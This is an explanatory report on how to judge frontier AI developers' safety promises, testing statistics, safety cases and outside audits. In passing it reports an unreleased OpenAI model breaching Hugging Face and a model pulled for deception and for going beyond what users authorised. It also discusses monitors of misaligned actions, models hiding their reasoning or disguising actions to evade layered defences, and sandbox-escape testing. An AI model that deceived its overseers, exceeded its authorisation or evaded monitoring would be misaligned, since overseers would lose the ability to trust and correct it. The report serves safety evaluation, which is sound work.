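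Before February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. This implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not build adequate safeguards in time. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that wording.

Under the earlier promise, Anthropic could at first loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this exception to cases where any developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. GovAI points out that this made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, although many people had thought the pause was binding and Anthropic had not corrected them.

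GovAI mainly worries that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing such a model would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps regulators, while a pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. A Risk Report that discloses a high risk but still justifies release is unlikely to have the same effect. GovAI also fears that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adopting Anthropic's new forms of disclosure.

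GovAI defends the change by arguing that the alternatives were worse. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, falling behind less careful developers, or kept it and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. GovAI preferred that Anthropic openly admit the limits, and noted that none of the existing protections became weaker. GovAI's initial reaction was rather negative but became more positive after it studied the Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

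GovAI argues persuasively that a promise nobody expects the company to keep has little value. But this doesn't show that Anthropic had to replace it with so few firm promises. GovAI itself suggests minimum staffing for the roadmap's safety goals and board approval for deploying models above a certain capability level, both of which would be relatively small burdens.

Anthropic has since delayed a model although no published rule clearly required it to. At the end of November 2026, it announced that it had postponed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January to strengthen its safeguards. Mathur reported that Amodei called the delay proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. Anthropic had written in its policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, so the delay fits its stated intentions.

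In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi describes a public argument between Amodei and the critic Nathan Calvin that is partly about whether such behaviour can replace a promise. Calvin complained that the new policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when Anthropic can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model. These are evidence of what Anthropic may do next time, but it could end a voluntary delay early, or decide against one, without breaking a promise.

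OpenAI has faced the same competitive problem. It paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 and later cited what it lost by pausing as a reason for common industry standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). If every leading developer had to meet the same conditions, a careful one would lose less by waiting.

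### OpenAI's duty to "sufficiently minimize" risk

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 is firmer than Anthropic's recommendations but less specific about what counts as success. Under the framework, safeguards "must" sufficiently minimise the risk before OpenAI releases a High model. This commits OpenAI to an outcome, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has achieved that outcome.

The duties at High also vary by area. For biology and chemistry, OpenAI requires security controls, and safeguards against misuse before external release. For cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale use inside the company. For AI self-improvement, the framework lists only security controls. A reader who knows only that a model is "High" therefore can't tell which protections OpenAI must put in place.

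To make the duty more concrete, OpenAI identifies the plausible ways the harm could happen, chooses safeguards for each, and sets a method and a pass mark for measuring how well each safeguard works. If OpenAI published the pass marks in advance, outsiders could compare them with the results. However, the framework contains only examples of safeguards and tests, which OpenAI says are not a definitive checklist.

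An outsider could therefore recognise a gross breach, such as the release of a High model with no safeguards, but could hardly prove that imperfect safeguards were insufficient. For this reason, the critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The critic wanted OpenAI to name the attackers it planned to withstand and those it did not, as Anthropic had done. People could see Anthropic's insider edit because the company had written down which attackers it excluded. If a developer names none, it can decide to withstand fewer attackers without changing its published framework.

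At the Critical tier, the framework also requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. To check whether OpenAI followed this rule for Astra, a reader would need to know when the company specified those safeguards and what work on the model continued before then.

OpenAI's clause on rivals works in the opposite direction from Anthropic's. Anthropic starts from modest commitments and adds to them if it has a clear lead or its competitors are careful. OpenAI starts from a general duty and may reduce its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. Three conditions apply:

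- the reduction must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge it;
- OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and the company must share information to support that claim.

The same critic welcomed the clause, partly because it might make OpenAI more willing to admit that its safeguards were inadequate, but did not trust the company to stay more protective than its rival. OpenAI might also be able to avoid the public acknowledgement, because the Safety Advisory Group already considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A careless rival could therefore lead the group to lower its standard in an ordinary decision, and it is unclear whether OpenAI would then have to announce an adjustment.

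### The rewrite of OpenAI's framework

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the announcement came after an unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described the changes as part of a broader tightening of its standards, with stronger monitoring and safeguards introduced earlier in development. It had also put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold.

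OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It seems not to have done so, since it classified Astra as Critical under the existing version. The new version does not appear to have come out by the end of November, so its requirements are unknown.

In the meantime, OpenAI has described some of its new practices in more concrete terms than the framework uses. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI wrote that it considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and that it now monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools. An inspector could check both, but these are only current practices, and OpenAI could drop them without breaking the new framework's rules unless it writes them into that framework.

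### Google DeepMind's wording

Google combines a duty to argue with recommended outcomes. The duty is to make a safety case for a model that reaches a Critical Capability Level. Releasing such a model without one would be a breach, but outsiders could tell only if Google disclosed whether the safety case existed.

Google's recommended outcomes are its security levels. These are goals without lists of measures, so a missing control would not by itself show that the company had fallen short. A recommended level is also not an unconditional promise.

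### The promises side by side

| Developer and threshold | What the text contains about safeguards | Form | Firmness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel chemical and biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Controls, which the company may replace with equally robust ones | Unconditional commitment |
| Anthropic, the same threshold | Strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe | Argument | Recommendation, which Anthropic expects to meet but does not guarantee |
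| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for a wider set of uses | Outcome | Unconditional commitment |
| Anthropic, the same threshold | Strong argument covering better-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND Level 4 | Argument | Recommendation |
| Anthropic, automated research and development | Security research, comprehensive logging, alignment tests and better internal red-teaming | Controls and projects | Stated plan |
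| Anthropic, "highly capable" models | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument or match its competitors' safeguards | Argument or outcome | Depends on competitors |
| OpenAI, High | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release | Outcome | Commitment, which OpenAI may relax if a rival lacks comparable safeguards |
| OpenAI, Critical | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards; sufficiently minimise the risk during development | Outcome | Commitment, with the same clause on rivals |
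| Google, Critical Capability Levels | Safety case | Argument | Requirement |
| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | Security level 2+ | Outcome | Recommendation |

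## Step four: weigh the evidence that the safeguards work

A developer can keep every promise in its framework and still have safeguards that fail. To estimate how likely that is, a reader has to examine what the developer has published about its tests, usually in the system card. The reader should note exactly what the developer claims, which tests support the claim, what those tests left out and which doubts remain.

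A system card might contain the sentence "Our filter robustly prevents misuse for biological weapons, and in testing it blocked all 300 attacks." No result could disprove the first half, because "robustly" has no agreed meaning. The second half reports a test but makes no claim about what will happen after release. A testable claim would be "When people with basic technical training use our public app to seek help with a known pathogen, the filter lets through fewer than 1% of their attempts."

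A reader can compare each part of that claim with the tests. If the testers wrote only in English and sent each attack as a single message, the results don't cover other languages or long conversations in which a user approaches the forbidden question gradually. If they attacked only the public app, the results may not apply to the version the developer sells to programmers.

### What 300 blocked attacks can show

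A filter that lets through 1% of attacks has about a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of blocking 300 independent attacks in a row. So if a filter blocks all 300, the result supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that it lets through less than 1% of attacks.

The same record is poor evidence for "less than 0.1%". A filter that lets through 0.1% of attacks would block all 300 about 74% of the time, so a clean record is just what one would expect from it. For 95% confidence, the testers need a number of attacks *n* for which 0.999ⁿ = 0.05, which is about 3,000. (The 3/*n* rule is a shortcut for this calculation.)

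| Claim about attacks that get through | Confidence after 300 blocked attacks | Blocked attacks needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2% | 99.8% | about 150 |
| Less than 1% | 95% | about 300 |
| Less than 0.5% | 78% | about 600 |
| Less than 0.1% | 26% | about 3,000 |
| Less than 0.01% | 3% | about 30,000 |

Every row describes the same filter and tests. The developer could truthfully publish any of these claims if it stated the confidence alongside. A claim of "less than 0.01%" sounds 200 times as strong as "less than 2%", but 300 attacks provide almost no support for it.

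"95% confidence" means that a filter letting through 1% or more of attacks would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the claim is 95% likely to be true, because that likelihood depends partly on how common bad filters are. If 90 of 100 filters let through 1% of attacks and the other ten let through none, about 14 will pass the test, and four or five of those will be bad.

A clean record is weaker evidence if the developer kept testing until it got one. Someone who tests 14 filters, each of which lets through 1% of attacks, has about an even chance that at least one will block all 300 attacks. A system card should report every round of testing, including failed rounds. If an attack gets through and the developer repairs the filter, the count should start again, because the earlier results belong to a different filter. If the developer leaves the filter as it is, that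 one success raises the number of attacks needed to support "less than 1%" from about 300 to about 475.

### Why attackers break the arithmetic

The calculation assumes that every attack has the same chance of success and that the attacks are independent. Test attacks are often less independent than that. If 300 prompts are 30 rewordings of each of ten ideas, a filter that stops one version of an idea will probably stop most of the others. The testers then have closer to ten trials than 300, and ten trials in which no attack succeeds only support the claim that fewer than about 26% of such ideas would work.

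Real attackers also learn from the responses they get, trying something else after a flat refusal and refining prompts that get a partial answer. If a filter has a single weakness that one random prompt in 100,000 would hit, a test with 3,000 random prompts would miss it 97% of the time, and the developer could truthfully report a success rate below 0.1%. An attacker whose software sends 100,000 random prompts has a 63% chance of finding the weakness, and one who builds on near misses may need far fewer. After an attacker finds it, nearly all their later attempts succeed, as do those of anyone they tell.

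For such attackers, it is more useful to measure how much skill and effort it takes to get through for the first time. Each trial is then a whole campaign by one team. If ten teams of specialists each spend a month on the filter and all fail, up to about 26% of similar teams could still succeed. That sounds much worse than "less than 0.1% of prompts", but it is closer to what the public needs to know. Bringing the figure down to 1% would require 300 teams to try and fail, and hardly any developer could hire that many.

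Defenders can learn too, because someone searching for a weakness leaves a trail of failed attempts. A developer that notices the trail can suspend the account before the search succeeds. Testers should therefore face the same monitoring as real attackers, and the developer should report how many attempts they made before it caught them. If the developer switched off account suspensions to let testers work faster, the result measures only the filter's strength and understates that of the whole system.

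OpenAI tests the barriers around models in training by having teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the live internet, break through security boundaries or contact agents that OpenAI means to keep separate. Because these attackers adapt, the tests provide better evidence than a fixed list of attacks. But that evidence depends on the models trying their hardest, and barriers that stop today's models may not stop the next one.

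### Evidence that adds something new

A long list of passed tests can provide little evidence that a safeguard works. Barrett and colleagues use Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, in which the value of evidence depends on how much it changes one's belief in a claim. If engineers were 90% sure before a test that a filter worked and 91% sure afterwards, the test added very little evidence, even though 91% is a high level of confidence.

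The method has a formula for the value of a second piece of evidence. If *C* is the claim, *E₁* the first result and *E₂* the second, then

P(*C* | *E₁* and *E₂*) / P(*C* | *E₁*) = P(*E₂* | *C* and *E₁*) / P(*E₂* | *E₁*).

A second result raises belief in the claim by a large factor when that result would be expected if the claim were true but surprising otherwise.

In an example with invented figures, a developer has tested its filter and now thinks its claim that the filter works is 60% likely to be true. If it runs the same attacks again, a good filter would pass 99% of the time and a bad one that passed before would pass 95% of the time, so another pass would raise the developer's confidence only to 61%. If it instead brings in specialists with new methods, a good filter would pass 90% of the time and a bad one only 20%, so a pass would raise its confidence to 87%. A reader who sees five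 test results in a system card should ask whether a bad filter that passed the first test would probably have passed the other four as well.

### Looking for reasons the claim might be false

In Assurance 2.0, the developer first builds a logical argument from the evidence to the safety claim, then looks for "defeaters", meaning doubts and objections, and finally decides whether it can accept the remaining doubts. A defeater can challenge the claim, the evidence, or the link between them. A published jailbreak contradicts the claim that a filter stops all weapon recipes. Finding that graders marked harmful answers as harmless discredits the evidence. If the testers wrote only in English, the evidence may be sound, but it doesn't support a claim about every language.

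Under this method, a claim counts as unsupported while anyone is still investigating a defeater to it, and so does every claim that depends on it. This is stricter than listing "limitations" in a system card and releasing the model. Readers can apply the same rule by checking whether the developer has answered each limitation, accepted it with reasons, or only mentioned it.

Some doubts can't be settled before release. Barrett and colleagues point out that nobody can assess how well a model would carry out a kind of cyberattack that nobody has thought of yet. A developer can watch for new attacks after release, but it can't be sure of detecting something it doesn't know how to look for. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, so that the argument depends less on foreseeing every attack.

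### Seven components at 99.3%

To see how doubts add up, Barrett and colleagues put numbers on a small part of a hypothetical safety case that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That part is the claim that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the system offline.

Three narrower claims support this one: monitoring detects every new type of attack within a day, staff update the safety case within another five days, and the system goes offline within a day after that. Each claim rests on evidence and on an assumption that the evidence is good enough, for example that a shutdown drill resembles a real emergency. That makes six components, and the seventh is the assumption that the three steps follow one another without delay.

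| Component | Illustrative confidence |
|---|---|
| Evidence that monitoring detects new attacks within a day | 0.6 |
| Assumption behind that evidence | 0.8 |
| Evidence that staff update the safety case within five days | 0.9 |
| Assumption behind that evidence | 0.9 |
| Evidence that the system goes offline within a day | 0.8 |
| Assumption behind that evidence | 0.7 |
| No delay between the steps | 0.8 |

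The argument as a whole is very weak, even though no single component looks hopeless. The product method multiplies the seven numbers and gives about 0.17. The sum-of-doubts method adds up each component's shortfall from 1 (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.5) and subtracts the total from 1 to get a lower limit for the overall confidence. Here the result is negative, so the lower limit is zero.

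Refuting one objection may not help much. In the example, one objection is that new attacks have sometimes gone unnoticed for many weeks. If the developer refuted it, raising the first number from 0.6 to 0.85, the product would rise only from 0.17 to 0.25.

They then worked backwards from an overall confidence of 95%. If all seven components have the same confidence *p*, the product method requires *p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* is 0.9927. The sum-of-doubts method requires 7*p* − 6 = 0.95, so *p* is 0.9929. Both round to 99.3%. If the developer is only 95% confident in each component, the product method gives an overall confidence of 0.95⁷, or about 70%.

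Such high confidence may be practical for components that rest on repeatable tests. Raising confidence that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed from 95% to 99.3% takes roughly 500 blocked attacks instead of 300. But one defeater in the example is that managers under pressure to keep the system online may not follow the shutdown procedure, and nobody can test that by creating 500 real emergencies.

A full safety case would have many more components. With 50 of them at 99.3% each, the product is again only about 70%. Barrett and colleagues add that even 95% may be too low where the possible harm is very serious.

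These figures depend on the structure of the argument, which here requires all seven components to hold. If a developer instead has two separate arguments for the same claim, each 90% convincing and with unrelated weaknesses, the claim fails only if both are wrong, so the overall confidence is 99%. Structure also matters in Anthropic's August Risk Report, where four weaker claims support a stronger one. That can be sound if each claim is a separate reason for the conclusion, but if the conclusion needs all four to be right, it can't be more certain than the weakest of them.

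Barrett and colleagues also say that both methods assume independence. The product method does, but the components probably aren't independent here, because the same budget and staff may support the monitoring, the updates and the shutdown. The sum of doubts gives a lower limit on overall confidence however the components are related, because the chance that at least one is wrong can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. With 95% for each of the seven, the true overall figure could therefore be anywhere from 65% to 95%.

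Multiplying can also lower a developer's score when its argument improves. For example, a developer that splits one vague claim into five precise ones has five numbers to multiply instead of one. Bloomfield and Rushby allow manual corrections for this, but these bring back the subjective judgement that the numbers were supposed to limit. They advise using the results mainly to compare versions of an argument and see where more work would help most.

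People who work with safety cases tend to distrust such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one positively. To make the starting probabilities reproducible, they propose having language models play a panel of experts. Anyone could then repeat the exercise and examine the reasoning, although the panel could be consistently wrong.

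The result is still useful without exact numbers. When a developer says it is highly confident in a safety claim, a reader can list everything that has to be true for the claim to hold. If the list has seven items and the evidence for several is only fair, the developer is probably overconfident.

### How the developers' frameworks score

Developers could avoid some of these arguments by writing down in advance how well a safeguard must perform. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) looked for such commitments in twelve companies' frameworks. The study comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management.

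A "key risk indicator" is a measurable sign of how much risk a model poses, such as its score on a test of weapons knowledge. A "key control indicator" measures how well a protection works, such as the share of attacks that a filter blocks. Developers should link the two with a rule that if the risk indicator reaches a certain value, the control indicator must reach a set value of its own. They should also explain why the remaining risk would then be acceptable. A capability threshold is the "if" half of this rule, and a target like those behind safety integrity levels (SILs) is the "then" half.

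The study calls a third element "assurance processes", meaning methods that provide positive evidence of safety where security and filters are not enough, such as a safety case about a model's goals. "Assurance" has a broader meaning in engineering, where it would also include evidence that the filters themselves work.

The assessors scored each framework on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas. The two areas most relevant to safeguards are "risk analysis and evaluation", which includes the indicators and the rules that connect them, and "risk treatment", which includes the protections, the assurance processes and the checks on whether the protections work.

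| | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 38% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 27% |
| Median of twelve companies | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 39% | 54% |

The last row describes an imaginary company that has copied the best existing practice on each criterion. It would score only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, its lowest score in the four areas. Copying competitors would therefore not be enough to give a company good rules about how well safeguards must work.

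All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will accept. Without such a limit, testing can't show that a safeguard is good enough. A filter that lets through 1% of serious attempts would allow one success in ten years if people made ten attempts a year, and 100 successes a year if they made 10,000. The developer has to say how many successes it could tolerate before anyone can judge whether 1% is low enough.

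The scores depend heavily on judgement. One researcher scored three of the areas and another scored the fourth, and two colleagues checked the results for consistency. The scorers had to decide, for example, whether a company had "partially" addressed a criterion, worth 25%, or "moderately", worth 50%. If all 65 criteria counted equally, one such decision would change the total by about 0.4 points, so three of them could reverse the order of Anthropic and OpenAI. It would take many more to account for the difference between 34% and 18%.

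The assessors took their standards from an earlier proposal that one of them, Siméon Campos, had helped to write. They also disclose that SaferAI had contributed to the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. However, they published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so anyone can dispute them.

The study measures whether a company has promised something in its framework, not how good the promised process is or whether the company follows it. It left out system cards, so a company with excellent tests and a vague framework would score badly. It also assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which is no longer in force. The scores measure how much evidence companies had committed to producing in 2025, not how much they have since produced for any particular model.

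### What a Safeguards Report contains

Evidence about a particular model belongs in a document such as OpenAI's Safeguards Report. The report needs to address each way the harm could happen separately, because a safeguard that works against one may be useless against another. For example, a filter on the model's answers does not stop a thief who has copied its weights.

Two reports can cover the same subjects with very different amounts of evidence, as these invented entries show.

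| Subject | Entry that gives little assurance | Entry that gives more |
|---|---|---|
| How the harm could happen | "Malicious users may misuse the model." | "A novice uses the public app to get instructions for growing a known pathogen." |
| Protections | "Filters and monitoring" | "A filter on every request and answer in the app; staff review flagged accounts within a day." |
| How well they work | "Extensive testing found no critical problems." | "Ten outside teams had four weeks each. Two got partial answers. We repaired the filter and both teams tried again for two weeks without success." |
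| Remaining risk | "Low" | "A skilled team might find a general jailbreak within months. We expect to notice within two days, based on 40 drills." |

The entries on the right give more assurance because each can turn out to be wrong, though a hurried reader might find them less reassuring because they list more problems. If a jailbreak circulates for three weeks before the company reacts, everyone will know that "within two days" was false, but almost nothing could prove "low" wrong.

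OpenAI writes these reports for its Safety Advisory Group, so the public sees only what the company includes in its system cards. Outsiders who read a sentence such as "our Safety Advisory Group found the safeguards sufficient" learn that people with access to the evidence were satisfied, but they can't weigh the evidence themselves from it alone.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began to ask for a more demanding document, the safety case. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the company's guidelines of 28 September cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. A good safety case for training therefore wouldn't show that the finished model is safe to release.

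The technical part of such a case concerns three subjects:

- **Alignment.** The developer should be able to show that training didn't reward the model for cheating. OpenAI recommends that AI agents and people both review the training data, and that the automated graders penalise attempts to exploit a test. Developers should also track whether the model recognises when someone is testing it, and set limits beyond which they will not continue. The graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that it doesn't learn to hide its intentions from the people who monitor that reasoning.
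- **Containment.** The developer should attack its own sandboxes, the closed environments in which it trains models, using versions of the model from the same training run. It should also attack every service the model can reach during training, such as a stored copy of web pages.
- **Monitoring.** A live system should catch nearly all misaligned actions, alert someone on call and be able to pause the run automatically. The developer should store records of what the agents did in a form that nobody can alter afterwards.

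Evidence about monitoring is especially hard to judge. If ten of a million actions are misaligned, a monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will raise about 1,000 false alarms and nine real ones. The developer then has to show that its staff will still take the nine real alarms seriously. It also has to estimate the 90% catch rate without knowing which misaligned actions the monitor missed. Planting known examples helps, but it only shows how well the monitor catches similar actions.

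Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported in August that OpenAI had designed its new system to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting "concerning activity". The target is precise, but it covers only activity that the system detects, and it doesn't show how the system performs in tests.

*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the most detail on who reviews the safety case. It says several senior managers should review it, including the head or vice-president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of the run should be accountable for the safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the affected run should pause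 automatically.

These rules give managers a personal reason to want good evidence, but may also give them a reason to classify an incident as minor, since a serious one would count against them. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would extend the veto to the board and technical staff, so that it doesn't rest with one level of management. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This seems sensible, because a failed attempt is still evidence that the model was willing to try.

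On 18 November, OpenAI described safety reviews that take place before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before release. At each stage, the company judges whether the protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and access. It relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of the model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls afterwards. Its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the wording does not specify how often this happens.

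OpenAI describes its approach as "defense in depth", with several layers so that one can fail without disaster. The benefit depends on whether the layers fail for different reasons. If three layers each miss 10% of dangerous actions independently, all three will miss only 0.1%. But if 1% of dangerous actions are of a kind that defeats every layer, for instance because the model has learned to disguise them, all three will miss about 1.1%, or 11 times as many. Testing each layer separately doesn't rule this out, so someone also has to test them together.

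According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. If so, a monitoring result for one model is weak evidence about a more capable successor. According to the report, this finding is why OpenAI proposes that the requirements for passing the first of its suggested industry-wide thresholds focus on how well developers can monitor their models.

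The guidelines also include public disclosure after the event. So far OpenAI has told the public a lot about how it plans to produce safety cases. Outsiders would need a safety case's claims, test results and reviewers' objections to judge how much assurance it has achieved. OpenAI has since agreed to let outside organisations examine parts of this evidence, in work that it says will complement its safety cases.

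### Can a safety case become paperwork?

A company that needs a safety case in order to proceed has an incentive to write one that supports proceeding. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", a document written to justify a decision someone has already made. Feakins and colleagues report a related objection from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead.

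Feakins and colleagues accept that this can happen, and think much of the current work on AI safety cases makes it more likely. Too often, they argue, a developer tests a finished model, finds nothing wrong and then writes an argument for release. Aircraft makers also test their engines, for instance against bird strikes, but passengers rely as well on thousands of earlier decisions that made an accident less likely. A proper safety case begins when design begins and continues until the system goes out of use. The developer identifies hazards, decides how much risk is acceptable and records how each decision reduced the risk. On this view, a good safety case already requires what Greenblatt is asking for.

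The reply is convincing about what a safety case should be, but less so as a prediction of what companies under commercial pressure will produce, since a company can fill in a document throughout development and still ignore it. By the same standard, OpenAI's September guidelines were only a partial answer because they covered a single stage of training. Feakins and colleagues object to splitting safety cases into separate stages because decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next. OpenAI's reviews now extend to release, but a series of separate approvals could still miss a problem that spans all the stages.

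thezvi has a different worry, about "enumeration". A developer can list every risk it has thought of, deal with each one and then treat the list as complete. Even if OpenAI followed all its guidelines, in thezvi's view, the result would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, though it would be far better than current practice. The guidelines do ask for written dissents, in which people imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain why. Those should bring out some missing risks, provided that the dissenters don't share the authors' assumptions.

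Outsiders can look for signs that a safety case has affected decisions. A case is more credible if its writers began it before the training run, changed it when results were bad, and recorded objections and the answers to them. The best sign is that a weak case has stopped something. At about the time it published its guidelines, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because tests had found more deception than in the previous model and a tendency to go beyond what users had authorised. This is good evidence that bad test results can stop a release at OpenAI, but not yet that a safety case can, because the company was only then setting out how to write one.

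## Step five: find out who checked, and how deeply

Most of the evidence in a system card comes from the company that wants to release the model. An outside check can make that evidence more credible, but "independently reviewed" may mean that someone read one report, or that a team worked inside the company for two years. A reader needs to know what the reviewers could see, how long they had, who paid them, and whether they assessed the safeguards or only checked whether the company had followed its own rules.

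Deep access and independence don't always go together. Before publishing its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic had its own model, Claude Mythos 5, review the section on misalignment. According to Clubic's French news report *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, the model could consult much of the company's internal messaging, confidential documents and source code, and it finished in 24 minutes. It judged the section honest but called one passage more reassuring than the facts supported. Claude was, however, assessing a risk that it might itself pose. METR's staff reviewed the same section independently, but with less access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the internal version of the report, which Anthropic had written.

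### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an outside audit of a frontier developer deserves. Higher levels need more time and deeper access, and rely less on the company's honesty.

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What they can expose | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps | Any deliberate concealment |
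| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | More of the workings of key systems; samples of logs; full safety cases; staff in several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Long-running concealment; secret training runs; skilled fraud |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | The inner workings of all models; any process or decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
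| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

A real fault shows how the levels differ. Clubic reports that Anthropic's filters for biological weapons were off for eleven months on the platforms where its contractors rate the models' answers. An internal setting had disabled both the blocking and the recording of alerts for about 133 million exchanges from a pool of some 50,000 contractors. Anthropic found the fault itself, then searched the exchanges and found no clearly worrying misuse. It still raised its estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but not negligible".

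AAL-1 auditors would probably have missed this fault. They would have tested the version that customers use, and they accept the company's statements on most other matters. Their conclusions apply to one system and soon go out of date.

At AAL-2, auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat some of the company's tests, compare its written rules with records of what staff did, and check that the model they examined is the one in use. They would have found the disabled filters if the contractors' platforms had been in their sample. But they assume that the parts they didn't sample resemble the parts they did, and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

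AAL-3 auditors can examine everything and monitor it continuously, so they would have had a good chance of noticing a platform that never raised an alert. But Brundage and colleagues think a very suspicious party would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are extremely high. AAL-4 is for parties like these, which could include the United States and China if they agreed on common safety standards. Several independently chosen teams would inspect buildings without warning, take hardware samples apart to look for tampering and pay rewards to whistleblowers. They should catch a company that had deliberately switched off its filters and hidden it.

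Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company, because an accurate finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. A company may guard its best-known product well while its staff use a riskier internal model. Someone may loosen a filter a month after the auditors tested it. Or the public service may be secure while the servers that hold the weights are not.

They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which might include any company that has produced a system within three months of the state of the art in the past year. When they wrote, a few recent assessments had reached AAL-1, and they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if developers and auditors invested in it. They considered AAL-4 infeasible and AAL-3 very difficult, tentatively putting the earliest date for AAL-3 at early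 2027.

### A thorough audit can end badly

An AAL indicates how much confidence the audit's findings warrant. Auditors at AAL-3 could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor.

In an invented example, 20 of 100 companies have a serious hidden fault. AAL-1 audits find 30% of these faults, AAL-3 audits find 90%, and neither raises false alarms. If all 100 companies have an AAL-1 audit, six get a bad result and 94 pass, of which 14 (15%) have the fault. If they all have an AAL-3 audit, 18 get a bad result and 82 pass, of which two (2.4%) have the fault. A pass at AAL-3 is therefore much stronger evidence that a company doesn't have the fault, but an AAL-3 audit is also three times as likely to end in a bad result. So a company that advertises its AAL without the findings has told the public very little.

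Brundage and colleagues expect companies to have a chance to fix problems before audit findings are published, so the published findings may also look better than what the auditors first saw. The fixes are good for safety, but readers should check whether the auditors list the problems that the company fixed.

The AAL is also independent of the capability tier. Either can be high or low whatever the other is, as this grid shows.

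| | AAL-1 audit | AAL-3 audit |
|---|---|---|
| **Model below every threshold** | Outsiders looked briefly. The model may be harmless, or better testing might move it up a tier. | Outsiders can say with high confidence whether the model belongs in the lower tier. They may find that it doesn't. |
| **Model at Critical** | The model is very dangerous without safeguards, and outsiders have ruled out only glaring faults in them, or have found some. | The model is just as dangerous without safeguards, but outsiders have strong evidence on whether the safeguards work. |

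The bottom-left corner is the easiest to misread, because "Critical" and "independently audited" together suggest that a very dangerous model is being closely supervised. In the invented example, 15% of the companies that passed at AAL-1 still had a serious fault. That rate might be tolerable for a model that can do little harm, but hardly for one that can break into well-defended networks by itself.

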